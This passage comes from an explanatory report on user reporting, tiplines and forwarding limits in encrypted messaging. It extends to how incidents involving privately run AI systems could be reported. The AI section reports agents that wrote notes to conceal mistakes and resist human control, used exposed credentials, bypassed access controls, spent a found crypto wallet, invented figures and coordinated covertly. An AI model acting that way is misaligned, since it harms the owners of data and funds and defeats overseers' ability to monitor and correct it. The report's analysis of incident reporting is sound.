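4. The recipient's phone decrypts the message, recomputes the code and rejects the message if the two codes do not match.
5. If the recipient reports the message, the phone sends the service the message, the random key, the code and the stamp. The service recomputes the code and checks that the stamp is its own.

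Kamara and colleagues summarise two guarantees that such a scheme needs. "Receiver binding" prevents a recipient from passing off a different message as the one the sender sent. "Sender binding" prevents an abuser from sending a message that the victim can read but that fails verification when the victim reports it. Facebook's original method for attachments lacked sender binding, so an abuser could have sent a picture that the victim saw but could not prove they had received. Cryptographers have since designed schemes that provide both guarantees.

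Franking authenticates single messages, but moderators usually need to see a conversation. Namavari and Ristenpart (2025) point out in *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* that a reporter can leave out messages without the service noticing. In their example, Bob's message may be a reply to something Alice wrote earlier. If she leaves that out of her report, he appears to be mocking a loss she has just told him about. Timestamps do not fully solve the problem, because Bob may have sent his message before the one about her loss reached him.

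Namavari and Ristenpart propose that the service count how many messages each person in a two-person chat has sent and received. Whenever a phone sends a message or confirms receiving one, the service includes the current counts in its stamp. Alice can still choose which messages to report. The moderator can put the reported messages in order and see how many are missing between them, but cannot read the missing ones. The service does not have to store the conversation. Namavari and Ristenpart prove that a dishonest user cannot falsify the order or hide the gaps, provided that the standard cryptographic tools are secure and the service runs the system honestly.

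### Which abuses reports bring to light

The Checkpoint study compares tips with circulating messages, but no study does the same for in-app reports. The nearest substitute is the opinion of the people who handle them. In *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn (2022) surveyed 13 people responding on behalf of services ranging from WhatsApp to a website with about 2,000 monthly users. She asked whether their service found user reports, automated content scanning or metadata most useful for detecting each of 12 types of abuse.

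User reports came first for nine types of abuse, including harassment, hate speech, self-harm and misinformation. They tied with scanning for the sexual exploitation of children, which includes grooming, and with both other techniques for spam. The exception was child sexual abuse imagery, for which seven respondents chose scanning and only two chose reports. Even among the nine services that scanned content automatically, reports came first for seven types of abuse. Pfefferkorn concludes that encryption may hinder the detection of most abuse much less than it hinders the detection of known abuse images.

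However, the overall result depends heavily on three small services. Lobste.rs, MetaFilter and Wikidata had fewer than 30,000 active users between them. Nine of the other ten respondents answered for services with at least tens of millions of active users each, and the tenth answered for a service that had closed. The table below shows how many respondents chose each technique for six types of abuse, with and without the small services.

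| Type of abuse | All 13: reports / scanning / metadata | Without the three small services: reports / scanning / metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 7 / 1 / 1 | 4 / 1 / 1 |
| Self-harm | 6 / 2 / 0 | 3 / 2 / 0 |
| Misinformation | 5 / 0 / 3 | 2 / 0 / 3 |
| Phishing and malware | 5 / 4 / 1 | 3 / 4 / 1 |
| Bots | 4 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | 2 / 7 / 0 | 1 / 6 / 0 |

Without the small services, reports rank first for five types rather than nine: harassment, hate speech, self-harm, pornography and intellectual property infringement. With so few respondents, one changed answer could alter several of these rankings. Pfefferkorn also lists eight limitations of the survey, including its reliance on her professional contacts and on what companies said about themselves. The survey did not define "most useful", so a respondent may have been thinking of the number of cases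 found, the rate of false alarms or the cost. Still, the result for harassment holds in both columns, which makes sense because the victim receives the message and has a reason to report it.

Abuse images often have no recipient who will report them. Some recipients asked for the images. Pfefferkorn notes that others are unwilling to report, and that poor reporting tools may be part of the reason. Only eight of the 12 services with in-app reporting let users report such images specifically. Better tools would not help when everyone in the chat wants the images. For those cases, *SEEK* (2026) proposes that an authorised body search stored encrypted messages for a keyword, learning only whether the word occurs. This would find offenders whom nobody reports, but it removes the recipient's choice about whether to disclose a message, which is the main reason that reporting is compatible with encryption.

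Many victims of harassment do not report it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by the Anti-Defamation League, a U.S. civil-rights organisation, in which 47% of people who had experienced harassment had not reported it. Earlier research suggests that many people expect a report to achieve nothing. Wang and colleagues interviewed 16 users of encrypted apps and found that privacy concerns were another reason not to report.

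### Privacy objections and how far the replies go

A report can expose people who never agreed to it. When WhatsApp sends a moderator five messages, some may contain private details about the reporter, the other person or somebody they were discussing. This is likely to matter most when the harasser is a former partner or relative, because the messages around the abuse are more intimate. Wang and colleagues' interviewees wanted to give moderators just enough information to decide the case, and some thought that reporting wasn't worth the loss of privacy.

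Defenders of reporting reply that encryption never required recipients to keep messages secret. Anyone who receives a threat can show it to a friend or the police, and a report button only makes it easier to show it to the service. This is a good argument for disclosing the threat itself, but it is weaker for the messages around it. Letting users choose which messages to include would reduce the exposure, and Namavari and Ristenpart's counters would reveal that some had been left out. A moderator who sees a gap may still have to ask for the missing messages before deciding.

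Franking raises a different worry, because it gives the service proof of who wrote a message. Without it, a person whose private messages leaked could plausibly say they were made up. Wang and colleagues note that franking preserves this deniability towards everyone except the moderators. The stamp depends on a key that only the service holds, so a journalist or blackmailer with a leaked report cannot verify it. But the service can, and a court or government could compel it to disclose what it found. In *Content Moderation on End-to-End Encrypted Systems*, Duan and Grimmelmann also ask whether, under U.S. law, a platform unlawfully intercepts messages when it helps to detect abuse in ones it should not be able to read.

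Reports and tips also leave records about people. Wang and colleagues' interviewees expected platforms to keep long histories of who had reported whom. They saw that these histories could help catch repeat offenders, but feared that a company might exploit them or fail to protect them. A tipline creates a similar collection outside the messaging company, and the forwarded items may contain other people's personal information. In both Indian studies, the researchers received anonymous identifiers instead of phone numbers, which limits what they can learn about users but not what the tipline's operator can learn. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) suggests that a service keeping a short archive of recent messages in case someone reports them could encrypt it with keys that expire, so that old messages become unreadable.

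People can also abuse reporting systems. Some platforms hide a post once enough users have reported it, and Wang and colleagues describe groups that exploit this to silence people they dislike. Franking prevents users from reporting invented messages, but it cannot stop a group from reporting a real and harmless one. Honest users make mistakes too. Pfefferkorn cites a trial in which Twitter let people in three countries report misinformation, and only about 10% of the reports were actionable. Tiplines face spam and deliberate attempts to fill their records with junk, so Kazemi and colleagues recommend menus and a limit on requests per user. These measures reduce the load, but someone still has to read the remaining reports, so the number a service can use depends on how many moderators or fact-checkers it pays.

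## User reports about privately run AI systems

When someone reports a threat on Facebook Messenger, the app sends Meta the message, the sender's account and proof that the message is genuine. A person reporting a privately run AI system usually has much less to send. They may not know which model they were using, and the company that made it may be unable to verify the report or act on it.

### Who can witness the harm

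The user sees the model's answers, and in a sealed chat may be the only person who does. The operator's staff can see far more, including the logs, the settings and what an agent did to the company's files. Outsiders see only what leaves the system. They may receive a scam message or a faked video, or learn from their server logs that an agent has broken in.

People who misuse a model have no reason to report themselves, so reports of misuse come mostly from outsiders. When a company misuses a model, its employees can also report it, but they may fear for their jobs. Users, outsiders and employees can all reveal misbehaviour by the model itself, and employees are best placed to explain it.

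### What a useful report contains

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of an agent's failure into three types. Some lie in the system itself, such as dangerous material in the training data. Others come from the context, as when hidden instructions on a web page hijack the agent. The rest are errors of understanding, such as misreading a request. Any of these could lead an agent to delete a database, so an investigator needs the agent's activity log, the system's documentation and a description of the tools it could use.

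Even reports about hosted models often lack basic facts. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers told them that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and, because laws differ by place, where the user was. Of these details, most of the reporting forms ask only for the model's name.

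For a hosted model, the provider can often fill the gaps from its own records. For a self-hosted one, the report has to supply everything:

- the exact model file and where the operator got it, since many people publish altered copies under similar names
- any further training, compression or removal of safeguards
- the operator's standing instructions to the model, and the settings that control how random its answers are
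- the tools and permissions the agent had
- the prompt, and a log of what followed

An ordinary user of a company's chatbot can provide the prompt and the answer but probably nothing else on this list, because only the operator has the rest.

These details matter because an AI transcript proves less than a forwarded message. A forwarded threat is itself the harmful content, and message franking can show who sent it, whereas anyone could have typed a transcript said to come from a self-hosted model. The model's maker can try the same prompt on its own copy, but a different answer proves little, because the operator may have retrained the model and answers vary between runs. Even a genuine transcript does not show whether the fault lay in the original model, later training or the operator's instructions. Tse and colleagues describe methods for inferring which base model an altered copy descends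 from, but these can fail when someone is trying to hide its origin.

### Where a report can go

Four of the 12 reporting channels that Longpre and colleagues compared belong to Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and each accepts reports only about its owner's products. The other eight accept reports about any system. The table shows five of the 12. HackerOne and Bugcrowd are companies that run flaw-reporting programmes for others, and the CERT Coordination Center is a software-security group at Carnegie Mellon University.

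| Channel | What people can report | Fields on the form | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 9–20 | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 7 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | 23–29 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | 19 | Yes |
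| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | 29 | No |

Reports to developers usually follow coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security. The finder tells the developer privately, waits while the developer prepares a fix, and then publishes. A coordinator such as CERT can contact several affected companies at once. Waiting helps less when a model has open weights. The developer can release a corrected model, but every old copy still has the flaw, and publication also tells attackers about it.

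Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects them all. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that Anthropic's and OpenAI's reporting channels existed. Their system, FLARE-AI, lets a person fill in one form and send it to dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. Only six fields are required, and the answers to three opening questions determine which others appear. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting. They also leave to future work the flaws that spread from one model to another through further training, the case that matters most for open weights.

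**Public databases.** Editors at the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, collect news stories and other documents about an event and group them under one incident number. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), a typical entry, contains an AI-generated summary of a news article and a note explaining why the event counts as an incident. Neither project can order a repair, but both let developers, regulators and other operators see that something similar has happened before.

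According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers of openly licensed models that pose "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable models, to track and report serious incidents. A company that modifies a model takes on these duties if its changes significantly alter what the model can do or how much risk it poses. If the changes are smaller, the duties stay with the original developer, who may never learn that the modified copy exists. The code's reporting deadlines start only when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, so a developer who cannot observe the model can comply fully while reporting almost nothing.

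In the United States, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far would not cover the OpenAI cases described below.

### What the counts leave out

By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database listed more than 1,300 incidents, a small number for a technology with over a billion users. The number depends heavily on what journalists choose to cover, and a list based on news coverage cannot include an incident until the press reports it. For example, OpenAI's agents began posting on a German wiki in mid-May 2026, but the first news reports appeared in September.

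Lists that rely on companies have a different bias. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* used an AI agent to search public documents for cases described in enough detail to assess. The search found 24, of which 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies taking part in the project shared two more anonymously. Anthropic's share may reflect how much it publishes more than how often its agents misbehave, and the paper warns that much worse incidents may be missing.

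Users produce a third kind of record when they post their conversations online. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 180,000 transcripts that people shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The researchers counted 698 incidents related to scheming, meaning that the AI appeared to deceive its user or work around instructions. Incidents rose 4.9-fold over the six months, though some of that rise may come from wider use of agents or greater willingness to post such stories. People also rarely post transcripts from confidential business systems.

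None of these figures shows how many of the systems were self-hosted or open-weight. The forms make this hard to count, because a model's name alone doesn't show who was running it. One compulsory question about where the model ran would make the count possible and would take reporters a few seconds to answer.

### A tipline for AI-made media

India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit is the most direct transfer so far of user reporting from messaging to AI. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checking organisations, opened it in March 2024 with support from Meta. People forward a suspicious video or audio clip to a WhatsApp number. The unit's staff run the clip through detection software, consult outside forensic experts when necessary, and reply with a verdict. Many of the unit's published reports concern real footage of a politician or business leader with a cloned voice added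 to promote an investment scheme.

The tipline works because it does not need the cooperation of the model's operator. A recipient who becomes suspicious of a clip can forward it to the unit, whether it was made on a private computer or with a hosted service. The Checkpoint tipline received most of the widely shared images, which gives some reason to expect good coverage of popular fakes. However, the study of Checkpoint did not measure video or audio, and when a cloned voice is used in a single phone call, the victim has nothing to forward.

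Finding that a clip is synthetic rarely shows which model made it, and almost never who ran the model. The unit can warn the public and a platform can remove the clip, but the model's developer learns little that would help prevent the next one. The design also has no obvious use against misbehaviour by AI agents, since an agent that wrecks its operator's files produces nothing for the public to forward.

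### Which of OpenAI's cases an outsider would have noticed

One way to estimate what outside reports would miss is to look at cases that a company found in its own systems. In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing accounts of its agents misbehaving, under the voluntary policy in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. By 16 October it had published 19. Most of the incidents dated from May or June, and many happened while OpenAI was training or testing models, so in those cases the company was both provider and operator.

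The table covers nine incidents, six from *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) and three from *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). For each incident, the second column lists the people who could have noticed something if a company had run the agent on its own servers.

| What the agent did | Who outside the company could have noticed |
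|---|---|
| Left notes telling itself not to be subservient to humans | Nobody |
| Left notes telling itself to conceal mistakes | Nobody |
| Used an internal software store as a message board for agents | Nobody |
| Invented earnings figures for a California county after using exposed credentials without permission | A reader who checked the figures, or the owner of the credentials |
| Uploaded a file so that it could cite it as a web source | A reader who examined the citation |
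| Put working files on public websites to share them with other agents | The sites' owners and visitors |
| Got round access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data | The website's administrators |
| Paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found | The wallet's owner |
| Entered an organisation's internal systems while looking up public data | The organisation's staff |

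Outsiders could have noticed six of the nine, but only by their effects. The wallet's owner would have seen a missing payment and probably blamed a human thief. OpenAI's records of the model's reasoning show that it considered whether it had permission and then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Only the operator has this evidence, which distinguishes a misbehaving agent from an ordinary theft. Such evidence may also become harder to find. OpenAI told Fortune that the written reasoning of its Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before.

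The three cases with no outside trace include the two sets of notes. These notes are arguably the most useful warnings of the nine cases because they show a model preparing to hide things. The first set appeared 27 times during training. A company running its own agent would find such notes only if it kept the reasoning logs and had a person or program read them.

OpenAI was slow to discover incidents even though it had the logs. It did not learn of the 26 June wallet payment until September, and Forlini reports that it took until August or September to discover three of the four June cases it disclosed in mid-October. In the hospital-data case, an automated grader had marked some of the agent's answers as correct. A small company with no safety team would probably do worse.

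Outsiders found one case first. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki and rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. DSEwiki is a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Its administrator was removing pages by 19 June, when one of the agents remarked on the deletions, but the public heard nothing until September. OpenAI had known for weeks and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, said it had kept quiet because the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

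The researchers could name OpenAI because the visits came from internet addresses associated with the company and from its own web-fetching service, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. A self-hosted agent would have used the addresses of its operator or of a server rental company. The researchers might still have identified the operator, but they could have identified the model's maker only if the operator chose to say which model it was using.

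Governments depend on the operator in the same way when they are the victim. On 18 June an OpenAI model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia, the responsible agency, on 10 September, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). Twelve weeks is slow, but OpenAI had searched its own records and was under public pressure to disclose what it found. An operator that had not searched its records would not have known there was anything to report.

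### Privacy, liability and the replies

The log that explains an incident may expose people who had nothing to do with it. An agent working for a clinic or a bank handles patient or customer records, and its log may reproduce them. Fortune (2026) reported that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed queries from agents, along with one user's access key. Attaching that page to a report as evidence would have spread the key further.

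Redaction software can remove names, account numbers and keys from a report, but timestamps are harder to deal with. The victim of a break-in needs the exact time to find the matching entry in its own records, but anyone who knows when a particular person was using the system could use that time to identify them. A reporter could give the exact time to the victim and only the month to a public database. This would keep the public from identifying the user, but not the victim, who may have a good claim to know who the user was.

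Another response is to leave the log where it is. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* distinguishes what a report should include from what developers and operators should keep and show to investigators on request. The first report can then be short and contain little personal data. This works only if the operator keeps logs and either trusts the investigator or must obey them. FLARE-AI reduces a different risk, that an attacker could steal a collection of reports about unrepaired flaws. A person can create a report on their own computer without giving a name, and the system stores nothing centrally, though recipients still hold their copies.

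A person who finds that an image model produces child sexual abuse material may commit an offence by saving an example, even to report it. Of the 12 reporting systems Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database offered guidance on this. FLARE-AI has users state at the start whether a report involves such material and, if it does, directs them to the proper authorities instead of accepting the file. The lack of guidance is especially serious for open-weight image generators, the usual tools for making this material.

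Liability may deter more reports than privacy does. An outside researcher may fear a lawsuit or a suspended account, and Longpre and colleagues call for safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people who look for flaws in good faith and follow agreed rules. These promises would not help a company whose own agent has leaked customer records, because its customers' lawyers could use the report as an admission.

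A trusted intermediary could help such a company by receiving the report, removing the company's identity and passing on the technical lesson. Companies shared two cases anonymously for *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, so some firms will accept this arrangement, though two is a very small number. Anonymity also makes reports harder to follow up, because nobody can ask an unknown reporter which version of the model was running. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat the anonymity of reporters and the enforcement of reporting as separate choices. A regulator could therefore require operators to report serious incidents and not publish their names. That would give a company like the one with the misbehaving agent a reason to report and less to fear. It would not make the fraudster report, because the regulator would have to find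 the fraudster before it could enforce the requirement.

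## Forwarding limits in encrypted messaging

The app applies a forwarding limit to every forwarded message, true or false, so unlike a report or a tip, the limit doesn't depend on a recipient doubting the message. It is an example of friction, a limit or delay that makes an action slower or harder without inspecting the content involved.

### How an app counts forwards

The service cannot read an encrypted message, but the phones at each end can, so the phones do the counting. On WhatsApp each message carries a hidden counter, according to WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp*, a page from a website that follows changes to the app. The process is roughly as follows:

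1. Someone writes a new message, and the app starts its counter at zero.
2. A recipient taps "forward". The app copies the message, adds one to the counter and encrypts the copy for the next chat.
3. The next phone decrypts the copy and reads the counter. It labels the message "Forwarded" or, once the count reaches five, "Forwarded many times", with a double arrow.
4. If the new recipient also wants to forward the message, the app checks the counter and limits how many chats they can choose.

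The counter does not record who wrote or forwarded the message. It measures the length of one chain, not the number of copies in circulation. According to WhatsApp's *How to prevent the spread of misinformation*, the second label appears after a chain of five or more chats. A prayer that five relatives forward in turn therefore gets the label, but if a political party itself posts a new video in 1,000 groups, every copy has a count of zero.

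WhatsApp has reported how the number of highly forwarded messages changed worldwide, so it must collect totals, though its announcements do not explain how. Totals reveal far less than the messages themselves would, but users have to trust that the company collects nothing more.

### From 256 chats to one

WhatsApp once let people forward a message to as many as 256 chats at a time. In 2018, false rumours about child kidnappers spread on the app in India and led to mob killings. WhatsApp announced its first limits that July (Meyer, 2018) and has tightened them several times since.

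| Date | Most chats a user can forward to at once |
|---|---|
| Before July 2018 | 256 |
| July 2018 | 20, or 5 in India |
| January 2019 | 5 worldwide |
| April 2020 | 1, if the message already has the "Forwarded many times" label |
| May 2022 | 1 group, if anyone has already forwarded the message |

In India, WhatsApp also removed the quick-forward button beside pictures and videos. The company wrote in an update to *More changes to forwarding* (2018) that it had evaluated the July limits for six months and that they had "significantly reduced" forwarding. It did not explain why it chose a limit of five. Fabrício Benevenuto, a Brazilian computer scientist who studies misinformation on WhatsApp, told Poynter (2019) that nobody outside the company knew whether it had tested the number before applying it.

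### Why a limit stops some messages and only slows others

Suppose everyone who shares a message sends it to φ groups of m people each, and a fraction α of the people who see it share it in turn. Each sharer then produces, on average, φ × m × α new sharers. The message spreads if this number is above 1, because each round of sharing is larger than the one before, and dies out if it is below 1. The threshold is α = 1 / (φ × m).

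WhatsApp's largest groups had 256 members when it introduced these limits. With m = 256 and φ = 20, the threshold is 1/5,120, or about 0.02%, so a message would spread if one viewer in 5,000 passed it on. At φ = 5 the threshold rises to about 0.08%, and at φ = 1 to about 0.4%.

Most groups are smaller. Daniels, a WhatsApp vice-president, wrote in *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* that most groups in Brazil had about six people. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) studied 5,953 groups that villagers in northern India shared with researchers. The study excluded groups of five or fewer, and its median group had 104 members. The table gives the share of viewers who must pass a message on for it to keep spreading.

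| Members per group | 256 groups per sharer | 20 groups | 5 groups | 1 group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0015% | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| 104 | 0.004% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17% |

The formula ignores overlapping membership, so it counts someone who belongs to three of the groups as three new viewers. It also assumes that every member reads every message. Real thresholds are therefore higher than those in the table, and real growth slows as fewer people remain who haven't seen the message.

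A forwarding limit can determine whether a mildly interesting message spreads. Suppose one in 1,000 viewers forwards the message, and each group has 256 members. If each sharer forwards it to 20 groups, that produces about five new sharers. With a limit of five groups, each sharer produces 1.28 new sharers, so the message spreads slowly. With a limit of one group, each produces 0.26, so the message soon disappears.

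If one viewer in 100 passes on an alarming rumour, each sharer produces 2.56 more even at one group per sharer, so the rumour keeps growing. The limit does slow it, though. With 20 groups per sharer, the fourth round of sharing is the first to bring in more than a million people. With five groups it is the sixth round, and with one group it is the 15th. If each round lasted six hours, getting to that point would take one day with 20 groups and nearly four days with one.

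Such a delay can give fact-checkers time to publish a correction before a rumour peaks. The fact-checks that Shahi and Hale studied took about three days to appear, so delaying the peak from the first day to the fourth may be enough.

A forwarding limit first stops the messages that people are least inclined to share. If people are more inclined to share false rumours than ordinary messages, tightening the limit could reduce the number of rumours in circulation while increasing the proportion of forwarded messages that are rumours.

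The one-chat limit of April 2020 also applied late, only after a chain of five forwards. If each sharer sent the alarming rumour to five groups, about 344,000 people would have shared it in the fifth round, or considerably fewer if the groups overlapped. The May 2022 rule closed much of this gap by restricting a message to one group after a single forward.

### Simulations on real networks of groups

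Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, used real groups instead of these imaginary ones. They joined public groups about politics and collected data from 414 in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia, starting 60 days before each country's national election and ending 15 days after it. They knew who belonged to which groups, so their simulations included the overlap in membership that the formula leaves out.

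Melo and colleagues used a model from the study of epidemics to simulate how a message spreads. A *susceptible* user has not seen the message, an *exposed* user has seen it but not shared it, and an *infected* user has shared it. The simulation starts with one randomly chosen infected user. In each step, infected users send the message to up to a set number of their groups, everyone in those groups becomes exposed, and some exposed users become infected. The researchers ran the simulation with limits of five, 20 and 256 groups.

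Lower limits slowed the message but did not contain it. Exposure grew fast under all three limits, and a message could reach the whole network within 60 steps. Melo and colleagues write in their results that limits can slow a message by a factor of about 10, but in their conclusion they put the factor at up to about 100, compared with the original limit of 256. They may have had different comparisons in mind, but they do not explain the difference.

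The model's assumptions partly explain why the limit failed to contain the message. In the basic version, nobody loses interest or learns that a rumour is false, so people who have seen a message can share it however much time has passed. A limit can then change only how long the message takes to reach everyone. Real messages fade. Of the images that appeared in more than one group, 80% lasted no more than two days.

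Melo and colleagues therefore ran another version in which messages expire. A message that lasted 100 steps still reached more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 usually led almost all of them to share it. But they ran this version only with a limit of five and a 10% chance of passing the message on. Under the simple formula, each sharer of such a message leads to 128 new ones in full-sized groups, which is far above the threshold. The result shows that a limit of five is too high to stop an extremely shareable message that stays fresh, but not how many ordinary rumours it would stop.

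A final version of the simulation used the real delays between posts to convert steps into minutes. In India, one such simulation exposed 60% of users within 200 minutes, while in Indonesia it took more than two weeks to infect 80%. Melo and colleagues noticed more automated, spam-like posting in the Indian groups, which may partly explain the faster spread there.

All of these groups were public and political, and the study predates the one-chat limit.

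### What WhatsApp's own figures measure

WhatsApp has reported that total forwards fell by about 25% worldwide after it set the limit of five. It also reported that the number of highly forwarded messages fell by 70% after it restricted them to one chat in April 2020, a result Tariq (2020) covered about three weeks later in *Spread of viral WhatsApp messages drops by 70%*.

These are large changes in behaviour across a service with billions of users, and no outside researcher could have measured them. But WhatsApp cannot read the messages, so nobody knows how many of the prevented forwards were false. In 2024 Mozilla asked the company how it measured its success, and WhatsApp cited these same falls in forwarding (*WhatsApp responds to our elections questions*). Mozilla, which was campaigning for tighter limits, replied that outsiders could not judge the limits without knowing what the company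 counted as success.

The 70% figure has other weaknesses. WhatsApp announced the limit during a surge in forwarding at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so some of the drop might have happened anyway. The company published no comparison with users who kept the old limit. The figure also counts only the kind of forwarding that the rule restricts. If everyone had previously sent labelled messages to five chats at once and now sent them to one, the number of these forwards would have fallen by 80% even if people wanted to share just as much. Finally, if someone saves a video and sends it as a new message, the video still spreads but is not counted as a forward.

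Liu and colleagues provide the best indication of what highly forwarded messages contain. In their Indian data, 74,037 messages had a forwarding count of five or more, about 1.5% of those with a recorded count. All 2,019 items with the "Forwarded many times" label that people had shared between October and December 2023 went to a professional fact-checker, who classed 401 as misinformation, 111 as hate speech and 116 as political propaganda. Another 1,149 were ordinary messages such as greetings, advertisements, local news and religious posts. For each piece of misinformation, the limit also slowed nearly three harmless messages. Participants chose which groups to share with the researchers and may have held back the worst ones.

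Liu and colleagues also estimated how far each kind of message travelled. They could see only about 2% of the groups a message might pass through, so they inferred the rest by fitting a branching tree to the times at which copies appeared. They estimated that harmful messages reached about five times as many people as normal ones, and they kept that figure when they published the study in 2026. This comparison makes the case for limits look stronger than it is, because the fact-checker looked for harmful messages only among items that had already gone viral. Harmful messages reached nearly twice as many people as harmless messages that had also gone viral.

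That smaller gap still supports the concern that people are more likely to forward harmful messages than other messages. A limit could therefore prevent more forwarding of harmful messages, but those messages are also more likely to keep spreading despite it.

### Exposure and belief

To learn whether friction changes what people see and believe, researchers need to impose it on some people and not others. WhatsApp has published no such trial of its forwarding limits. The closest is an experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, reported in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited more than 700 WhatsApp users and randomly assigned some to turn off automatic downloading of pictures, video and audio for three weeks. These users could still tap a file to open it, but the researchers asked them not to and monitored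 whether they complied.

A few days after the election, participants answered questions about false rumours and true headlines from the campaign. Those without automatic downloads recalled fewer of the false rumours, by 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 35th percentile. Their recall of true news also fell, but by much less.

On average, they were no better at judging whether the rumours were true, and the change did not affect political polarisation or well-being. But the effect on judging rumours depended on how much political content people had been receiving on WhatsApp. Those who had received it several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who had rarely received any became worse. One possible reason is that heavy users saw fewer repeated falsehoods while light users lost some of the little news they got, but the experiment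 was not designed to test this.

The experiment is good evidence that friction can reduce exposure to falsehoods, and that three weeks of lower exposure does little to change beliefs. It is weaker evidence about forwarding limits, because turning off downloads affects only one person's phone, while a forwarding limit slows a rumour across the whole network. Turning off downloads is also a stronger intervention for that person, who goes without nearly all shared media.

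Lower exposure may be worth having even if average beliefs stay the same. A mob needs only a few dozen people to hear a rumour and act on it the same evening, so a delay might prevent violence without changing the results of a survey of beliefs. Neither WhatsApp's figures nor the Brazilian experiment measured violence.

WhatsApp labels forwarded messages to influence what people believe, but many people do not understand the labels. Researchers at Loughborough University interviewed 102 users of messaging apps in the UK and found that they often misread the "Forwarded" and "Forwarded many times" tags (Opinium, *WhatsApp's 'forwarded' and 'forwarded many times' tags may not prevent the spread*). The team later surveyed 2,000 people and reported that the results confirmed the interview findings (Everyday Misinformation Project, *Misinformation on Personal Messaging*, 2024).

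The labels do not include a warning that a message may be false. WhatsApp told Mozilla that it had tested several versions and that more complex wording could work less well, particularly for people who read poorly. It also argued that researchers who study labels separately from forwarding limits miss how the two work together. WhatsApp may be right, but it has not published the tests. A clearer warning would also have a drawback, because in the Indian sample it would have appeared on more harmless messages than harmful ones.

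### Who pays for the limit and who gets round it

The app applies the same forwarding limits to organisers as to people who spread rumours. For example, a volunteer might receive a forwarded notice that a polling station has moved and want to tell 40 neighbourhood groups. In 2018, outside India, that took two forwards. Under the limit of five it took eight, and under the May 2022 rule it takes 40. Someone who writes a new message faces only the limit of five, so the rules most restrict people who pass on information from others, including information from a health ministry or an election office.

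WhatsApp accepts that its limits also hinder harmless messages. "Is all forwarding bad? Certainly not," WhatsApp wrote when it introduced the one-chat limit, noting that people were using the app to organise public support for health workers. In 2024 it refused Mozilla's request for a "pause and reflect" step during elections, partly because more friction would hinder harmless messages even more. It added that limits in one country would miss voters living abroad. Mozilla agreed that these difficulties were real but thought a company of WhatsApp's size could overcome them.

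Forwarding limits protect privacy because they apply regardless of what a message says. No moderator reads the message, and nobody has to draw up a list of forbidden content. An exemption for polling-station notices would require software that could recognise them.

People determined to spread something can easily avoid the limit. The limit applies to each act of forwarding, so they can forward the message again to more chats. They can also save a picture and send it as a new message, which resets the counter. When Poynter (2018) covered the first limits, fact-checkers in Brazil had already seen people do this to remove the "Forwarded" label.

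*Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini et al., 2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and concluded that users could easily circumvent the restrictions. Among duplicates of content that WhatsApp had labelled "Forwarded many times", 59% lacked the label. Some lacked it for reasons other than deliberate evasion. WhatsApp counts forwards along each chain, so a video that two people upload separately has two counts, and a copy that arrives by a short route has a low count. In either case, the recipient sees no sign that the video has gone viral.

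Forwarding limits work mainly on casual sharers. Evading a limit is trivial for a paid campaign worker, but the effort is enough to put off someone who forwards things out of habit. The limits are still useful against a rumour that depends on thousands of casual sharers, even if a professional started it. WhatsApp deals with bulk senders by banning accounts that behave suspiciously.

### India's demand for the first sender

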